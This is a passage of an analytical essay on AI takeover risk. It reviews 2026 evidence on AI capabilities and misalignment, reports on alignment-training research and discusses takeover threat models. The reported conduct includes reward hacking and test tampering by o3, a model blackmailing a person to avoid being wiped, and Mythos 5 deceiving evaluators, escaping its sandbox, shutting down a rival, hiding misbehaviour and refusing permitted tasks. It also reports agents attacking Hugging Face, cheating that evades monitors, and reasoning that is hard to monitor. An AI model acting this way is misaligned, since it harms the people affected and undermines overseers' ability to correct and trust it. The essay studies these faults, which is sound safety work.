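Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of several tests into an index of cyber ability. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report scores of 157 for a model released in March, 165 for Mythos Preview in April and 171 for the leading models in October. The best model that anyone could download scored 160, about six or seven months behind the leading models. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

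The imaginary company in Zero Energy had no employees, so the models could not get in by tricking one, as human intruders often do. The models formed hypotheses about the software, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. This is a reason to raise *r*, the chance in the earlier calculation that the first workable route to a takeover needs no deep model of people.

It is not a strong reason, because the range had no human defenders either. An intruder in a real company has to guess what security staff will notice and how they will react. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as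 proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British organisations' networks on their own.

### AI research and other office work

An AI that helped to build its successors could increase its power, or theirs, without dealing with many people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents, AIs that carry out long tasks on a computer, finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may be due to researchers changing which tasks they give the agents.

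The results behind the average differ widely. The table combines OpenAI's figures for particular tasks with the figures for broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
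| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The agents tended to do better at communication than at engineering, the opposite of what one would expect if abilities that have little to do with people were ahead of the rest. The comparison is crude, though, because the communication tasks may have been easier, and a mistake in a summary is easier to miss than a program crash.

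People still have most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage for long.

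Researchers disagree about how fast AI capabilities are advancing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He thinks forecasts based on them greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can manage, and that OpenAI's own figures show this.

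A small trial at Epoch AI supports Naam's point about messy work. Researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own jobs, with about as much background as a new employee would get. The best models did well on clearly defined programming and data analysis but poorly on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. None reliably met Epoch's standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models didn't meet the standard for employees either.

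Naam and METR may both be right, since a model can improve quickly and still be worse than a good employee. For the ignorance version, the models' specific weaknesses matter more. The models are bad at deciding which experiments are worth running, which takes judgement but not much insight into human values. This weakness limits what they can do, but it doesn't suggest that they fail to understand people.

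### Science

Protein design is a fairly pure case of an ability that has nothing to do with people, because whether a protein sticks to its target does not depend on what anyone thinks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes a test in which GPT-6.2 reasoned and wrote code to design the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, including one that some cancers use to evade the immune system. Specialised biology models then proposed amino-acid sequences to produce those shapes and helped choose which candidates to make.

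A laboratory tested 322 candidate proteins, and 35 of them bound to their targets. One target had 18 successes and another had only one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). GPT-6.2 therefore did part of a job that used to need specialised software at every step. It was clearly weak at a related task, predicting the complete structure of a protein.

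Mathematics depends even less on modelling people, and language models recently helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* contrasts this with robots that still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

### Moving things

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid with two three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task ten times in unfamiliar rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

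Every model could walk the robot to its destination, and GPT-6.2 Astra played the toy piano perfectly. But in 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

Real robots are also slow. GPT-6 Astra can steer a robot arm, but it has to stop for seconds at a time to think about the next movement, as Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains. Epoch AI estimates that robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people. It considers this less serious than their trouble in new settings, since most demonstrations show a robot doing a task in the place where its makers trained it for that task.

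### Readers and self-taught players

All the general systems in these tests learned from human text. The model that broke into Zero Energy had learned from an enormous number of ordinary people describing what they wanted, feared and regretted. It may not have used any of that knowledge in the hacking, but high scores in hacking or biology can't show whether an AI without it would have done equally well.

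Other systems have learned without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and let it play against itself, starting with random moves. Within hours it played chess better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. Its training included no data about people, but it was superhuman only at those three board games.

A machine can teach itself a board game because the rules give it a perfect simulation of what each move will do, and every game has a clear result. It can easily play millions of games. Running a company or a war offers neither advantage. Hacking is closer to chess than most routes to power are, because developers can copy and reset a practice network, and a break-in either works or doesn't. A self-taught hacking AI that knows nothing about people is therefore easier to imagine than a self-taught general intelligence.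 But software is full of names, messages and instructions that people wrote for other people, and an AI that couldn't read them would start at a disadvantage.

Neither language models nor AlphaZero can show whether an AI could become broadly capable without learning about people. Language models learned from human writing, and AlphaZero, which learned without human examples, only plays board games. A direct test would need a general system trained from scratch on material with as little human content as possible, such as simulated physics, and none of the leading general models was trained that way. Researchers could measure how well such a system hacks, plans and does science, and how much it knows about what people value.

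Some fields allow a partial comparison between models trained on text and specialised ones. In early November 2026, the researcher Xinming Tu tested how well language models predict the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Anthropic's latest models did better than specialised models trained on large collections of protein sequences, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. On a test of building proteins around required features, 43.7% of the designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for the specialised program RFdiffusion.

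In robotics, similarly, GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score on a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, ahead of models built for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that it did so by excelling at tasks that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. The robot models were better at precise movements. Many of them also draw on human data, since they build on models that learned from pictures and text.

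These results suggest that training on a wide range of text helps an AI even with subjects that have nothing to do with people, although some scientists suspect that the protein results partly reproduce the training data. If broad training does help, developers who want a powerful general AI have a commercial reason to use it. But specialised models are still much better at predicting protein structures.

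Language models may also be developing a general ability to learn that would require little knowledge of people. ARC-AGI-3 uses abstract puzzle worlds to test how efficiently an AI picks up new skills. With OpenAI-specific supporting software, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used about half as many actions per level as human players, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software.

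Epoch AI's trial with a video game gives a rougher check. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of *Slay the Spire*, a card-based strategy game, at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, and the models' training data included a lot about it. The sequel came out in 2026, and their training data included less about it. GPT-6 Astra still won 35% of its games of the sequel at the hardest setting, where the best human players win about 95%. So the model was not just repeating advice from its training data, though it had still been trained on a great deal of text before it learned the new game.

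### Training with less human text

Developers now get much of a model's ability from practice after pre-training, such as solving maths and programming problems for reward, which Byrnes foresaw. If practice kept growing in importance, a future system might get little of its ability from human text.

OpenAI has published a measurement that bears on this, the perplexity of its models after pre-training and before anything else. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the text has *N* pieces, and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the piece that actually came next each time, then

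perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

By this measure, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2.

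For almost three years, OpenAI's models became much better at programming and mathematics while hardly improving at predicting text. This suggests that an AI can gain a lot of useful power without learning much more about people from what they write. But the measurement of text prediction has weaknesses. OpenAI admits that it used a small sample of text, different models divide text into pieces differently, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the apparent lack of improvement is an artefact. Models are also later trained on people's ratings of answers, from which they can learn what people like.

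The flat stretch began with GPT-4, which already did well on the ETHICS questions. Later models also scored high on moral questions, which suggests that the extra practice didn't erase this knowledge.

Some researchers have removed human examples from the later stage of training altogether. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model called R1-Zero for correct answers without giving it any human solutions to copy. Its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71%. A few months later, an academic team trained the Absolute Zero Reasoner, again without human solutions, and had it make up its own practice problems. Unlike AlphaZero, which their names recall, both systems began as language models that had learned from human text.

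A real return to AlphaZero's approach would mean replacing pre-training as well. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has argued since 2025 that AI will learn mainly from its own experience rather than human data. If he is right about general systems, and developers also stop starting from language models, the chance that an AI lacks value knowledge it didn't need on its way to power (*u*₁) could become high again. Replacing human text with text written by other AIs would probably make less difference, because those AIs learned their concepts from people.

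### From tasks to a takeover

An AI that can do every task in these tests would still need resources. The 100,000 copies of the best human hacker imagined in the 2019 thread now have a rough price. At $168 each, 100,000 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's would cost about $17 million. A large company could easily afford that, but the AI would have to earn or steal the money and run on chips that other people own and can switch off.

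To take over, an AI would also need to be able to act in the physical world. AI is less like Pinker's "impotent brain in a vat" than it was, because an AI that gets into a factory's computers can stop the machines. But it will need people to keep the machines running until robots can do repairs in unfamiliar places. So an AI could become able to do enormous damage, which requires less understanding of people, well before it could take and keep control.

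Zero Energy did not change while the models spent hours studying it, but real organisations can disconnect machines, repair flaws and call for help, and they can use AI to do so. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, so an AI attempting a takeover might face many other AIs nearly as capable as itself. Knowing what people will notice, whom they will trust and what they will give up to keep the electricity on would help an AI beat them when they fight back.

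A takeover is therefore probably more likely than any single break-in to require a deep model of people. Suppose a takeover had ten stages, each with a 90% chance of being possible without such a model. If the stages were independent, the chance that all ten were possible without one would be about 35%. They probably aren't independent, because an AI with vastly better technology than its opponents might be able to ignore what people think at every stage.

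## Frontier systems that know what is wanted and do otherwise

Language models learned a great deal about what people value before any of them could take over the world, so the ignorance version of the scenario doesn't fit them well. The repair version, in which developers can see that a system is misaligned but can't fix it in time, still might. The best evidence on whether this could happen is how the leading models have behaved since 2025.

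Reward hacking, a recurring fault in frontier systems, means earning a high score in training or testing by means the task-setter did not want. In June 2025 METR reported how often leading models did this on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer already computed by the scoring software, submitted it as its own, and tampered with the timing measurement. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* later returned to the task that was easiest to cheat on, in which a model has to speed up a training script without changing its output.

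METR found that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, but in fewer than 1% at a much larger set of software tasks. On RE-Bench the models could read the scoring software, which may explain much of the difference. METR also asked o3 ten times whether what it had done was what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time. On a task where o3 usually cheated, telling it to solve the task in the intended way made little difference, and it still cheated in most of its attempts.

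The ten answers show that o3 could tell what the user wanted, but not that it considered this while working. It probably didn't just fail to use what it knew, as Llama did in the story of the sour milk. A reminder helped Llama a great deal, but reminding o3 of what the user wanted barely changed its behaviour. It is more likely that training had rewarded o3 for results, and that it pursued them even when it could tell that nobody wanted them obtained that way.

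In other tests, the model recognises the ethical problem before it acts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that Anthropic had placed in a fictional company and told to serve American interests. The model learns from the company's emails that a man is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It reasons that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", calls this an ethical grey area, and decides to do it anyway because the stakes are high. This looks a lot like Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want and doesn't care.

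Kutasov and colleagues offer another explanation. They think the model reads the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and draws on what it learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. So an AI that seems to be defending its own existence may partly be acting out a fictional role. This would matter for how developers fix the fault, but it would not lessen the harm to a real person in Kyle's position.

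### Newer models

The models of 2026 are far more capable, and some of their faults are more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model the company was using internally. According to ITmedia's Japanese news article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, Mythos 5 misled evaluators and users about the quality of its work and tried to get round the restrictions of its test environment. In one experiment, where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and scores, Mythos 5 shut down a rival. It also hid its bad behaviour from the evaluation.

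Anthropic set up these situations to bring out dangerous tendencies, so they don't show how often Mythos 5 would do such things in ordinary use. Mythos 5 also sometimes refused tasks it had permission to do, because it judged that they might cause harm. It evidently had some grasp of harm but acted on it only in some situations.

Some incidents have affected outsiders. *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (Infobae, 2026) reports that agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security cheated to get a good mark, tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) adds that the agents took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic mentions cyberattacks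 by Claude and other AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

At least one of these faults has since become much rarer. In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models used passwords or files from outside a sandbox, a closed test environment, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in a few per cent of scenarios, about as often as Claude Opus 5.5, while Mythos 5 had done it in well over a third. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes similar tests for GPT-6.2. They check whether agents get round an explicit refusal of permission, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. All such rates are harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested. OpenAI found that models especially prone to thinking about how they are being tested respected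 warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what might be expected.

### Can developers repair these faults?

Anthropic found that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail people in tests, and its researchers considered three explanations: the training meant to make the models behave well had rewarded the wrong thing, the training meant to make them capable had done so, or the safety training had left gaps. Kutasov and colleagues now think the gaps were mostly responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the blackmail happened when a model was working as an agent, with tools and a task of its own.

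The obvious remedy was to train the models on situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with other kinds of training. They measured how often each version blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in tests that gave it the opportunity.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
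| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that text | 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little until the examples included reasons for the behaviour. In another set of conversations, the AI advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The AI itself was never tempted in these conversations, but training on them worked as well as the best examples of resisting temptation, with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

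The more important difference was in a broader automated audit, beyond the three temptations. Training on situations like the test improved the models' results on that test without reducing misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the advice improved both. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such direct training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. It would be like teaching the customer-service AI in the opening story to leave the complaints form alone without teaching it why customers need one.

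The last row of the table bears on Maxwell's objection. In the rewriting step, Claude compares a draft of the advice with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why) and improves the draft. Leaving this step out raised the rate from 1% to 19%, so most of the benefit came from the model's ability to understand the principles and apply them to a new case. Developers used some of the model's knowledge of values to change its motivation, or at least its behaviour, which is close to what Maxwell hoped would be possible.

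Kutasov and colleagues also improved models' behaviour by training them on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described difficult conversations with users. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect. Models read documents about a set of intended values before they were given examples of good behaviour. Two models that saw the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. This is encouraging because developers can choose the documents. It also shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one set of values in a real model, much as many reward functions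 can explain the same human choices.

Lindsey's assessment in December 2026 was gloomier. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both documents come from Anthropic and were published seven months apart.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training generalised poorly, and they had to try many datasets to find some that worked better. They worked mainly on older and smaller models, and they say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded that. Lindsey was writing after another half-year of incidents with much stronger models.

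Mythos 5 supports this reading. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic had used these techniques on every model it released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in the tests. Mythos 5 was presumably trained with them too, yet it often went outside its sandbox. Teaching a model not to blackmail evidently didn't teach it to stay in its sandbox when it had a task to finish. The two temptations may look alike to people, but leaving the sandbox to finish a task resembles the kind of success that developers reward thousands of times in training, and blackmail doesn't.

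### When punishment hides a fault

A falling rate can mean that developers have repaired a fault or that they have taught the model to hide it. Some invented numbers show how the second can happen. Suppose honest work earns an AI 0.5 points on average. Cheating earns 1 point if nobody notices and costs 1 point if somebody does. If *d* is the chance of being caught, cheating earns on average

(1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*

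A clumsy cheat that the monitor catches 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average, so training discourages it. A subtle cheat that the monitor catches 10% of the time earns 0.8, which is better than honest work, so training encourages it. Suppose the AI starts by cheating clumsily in 30% of its attempts and ends by cheating subtly in 30% of them. The developers see the rate of detected cheating fall from 27% to 3%, although the AI cheats as often as before.

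Christiano and Wiblin report that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. That may not be why Mythos 5.2 did so well in the sandbox, since Anthropic could have fixed the cause, and Opus 5.5 had already reached a similar rate. To find out which explanation is right, developers need tests that don't resemble anything used in training, such as the broader audit that exposed the weakness of direct training on blackmail scenarios.

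### Losing the lead, ignoring the tests or patching the symptoms

According to the 2019 forecast quoted earlier, a careful team stuck at a roadblock would lose its lead, ignore some of its tests, or keep patching symptoms. The record of the past year fits some of these outcomes better than others.

There is little evidence that alignment problems have made anyone lose a lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In a reply quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says he thinks this probably sacrificed a significant part of a lead of several months. But Anthropic delayed because other people might use the models to attack computers, not because it couldn't align them. The delay shows that a company will sometimes give up part of its lead for safety.

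The forecast also assumed a careful team several years ahead of everyone else. Amodei was talking about months, which gives a company much less time to take a system apart and start again. Anthropic also hasn't slowed down much. In September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, while METR was still gathering data for its estimate that the company's progress had about doubled in speed, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

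The evidence that companies ignore tests is stronger but more disputed. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned in October 2026 and said that the companies building this technology aren't being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, discusses his resignation together with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the same week. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns. Anthropic has dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

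A company can also miss a warning unintentionally. Anthropic sets capability thresholds at which its models would call for more caution, including one for automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If the company and outside reviewers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company can continue without more caution in good faith.

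However, ITmedia reports that in August Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which a company ignoring its tests would have had little reason to do. In October it began giving a team from METR roughly the same access as employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its findings. This makes it harder for the company to quietly overlook a bad result, although it doesn't oblige the company to stop.

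The clearest example of these paths is patching symptoms. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios like the blackmail test and got its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic noticed this, had a plausible explanation for the failure within months, and changed its methods for the next model. The new methods worked beyond the cases used in training. This differs from the forecast, in which the team never understands what is generating the failures.

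Developers don't yet have a comparable remedy for reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues think that fully aligning a leading model will require developers to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. That is difficult when a task is too complex for anyone to check properly, because the reward then depends on what looks good to the checker. More capable models also do more tasks of this kind. So the patches seem to work for faults caused by missing examples, but less well for reward hacking, which training keeps creating.

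### Low risk, for now

Anthropic has argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would do little harm, and that severe misalignment that is pervasive but unnoticed is very unlikely. It also expects its safeguards to catch much of what remains. It lists as one limitation of this argument that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

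In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

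The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no cuts, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Their criticism is more credible because they agreed with the company about the overall level of risk.

Safety that depends on a model's limited abilities will be lost as abilities grow, unless alignment or safeguards improve quickly enough to replace it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a 2% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 40% chance of succeeding, the risk is 2%, twenty times as high.

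Published assessments have moved in this direction. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with a risk that Anthropic called very low but not negligible. By mid-2026 METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This is far from a takeover, which would also require the agents to avoid discovery and gain much greater resources. But such a deployment is the kind of small failed attempt that Barnett expected to come first.

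### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thinks the chance would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful and hopes the real figure is much lower, but still calls the risk exceptionally high.

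Christiano said that he has no model for calculating a number and that any figure is a subjective opinion. His own estimates have changed. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

Christiano also argued, to Dewey's encouragement, that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people. His worry is about what training rewards, not whether AIs will understand us. According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, current methods produce models that want high scores and that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Such an AI could understand people's values perfectly well and use that knowledge to predict what its graders will accept.

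An AI's behaviour would have to escalate a long way to get from cheating on a test to taking over the world. Christiano uses the Hugging Face incident to show how some of this escalation could happen. The agents were trying to get a good mark, found that the system around them stood in the way, and gained control of more and more of it. Christiano and Wiblin point out two main differences between the incident and a takeover attempt: the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they didn't aim to take over completely.

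Those are large omissions. Cheating on several tasks shows skill and a disregard for what people want, but it is weak evidence that an AI wants to take over the world. The evidence would be stronger if agents had gone on resisting after people tried to shut them down. Still, an AI wouldn't need to want power for its own sake. If it cared about its score over a long enough period, people who might lower the score or switch it off would become obstacles, and at some level of ability it could be worth removing them. It therefore matters how far ahead today's models look when they pursue a score, and we can't tell that from cheating on tasks that last a few hours.

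Christiano's timeline also depends on AI speeding up AI research. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he says there is a reasonable chance that companies will produce systems much better than humans at almost everything within a year. He adds that the methods for assessing risk are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. If progress is slower, developers will have more time for investigations like Anthropic's work on blackmail. Christiano describes the available fixes as "promising but partial", which is a fair description of that work.

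### Reasons for optimism

The same record also supports a more hopeful reading. Developers found these faults while their models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, a point Kutasov and colleagues make about blackmail. Most of the worst behaviour occurred in tests that researchers had designed to provoke it, and they published the results. This is roughly what Shah expected developers to do.

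Some of the improvements are also large. Blackmail in Anthropic's tests went from common to absent between two generations of models, and the share of scenarios in which models went outside the sandbox fell from more than a third to a few per cent within a few months. The successful training drew on the models' understanding of ethics, which improves with capability. If that pattern held, more capable models would be easier to align in at least one respect.

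Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is very worried about future models but calls most current language models pretty well aligned (evhub 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). If he had to choose between what an older model, Claude 3 Opus, would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would want, he says it would be a close call, but he would probably pick Claude.

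Lower failure rates don't automatically mean less harm. Anthropic said the first Mythos model could be both the best-aligned model so far and the one with the most dangerous failures, in a passage thezvi discusses in *Claude Mythos*. A more capable model gets more important work and less supervision. If a fault becomes ten times rarer per task while companies give their agents a hundred times as many tasks, it will happen ten times as often.

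One of the best ways to find faults early has been to read the reasoning that models write down before they answer. In 2025 this looked quite dependable. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which models used clues they had to reason about in writing, and an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that they had used them. Newer models need to write down less. Lindsey says that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is therefore working on ways to look for misaligned intentions directly in a model's internal activity.
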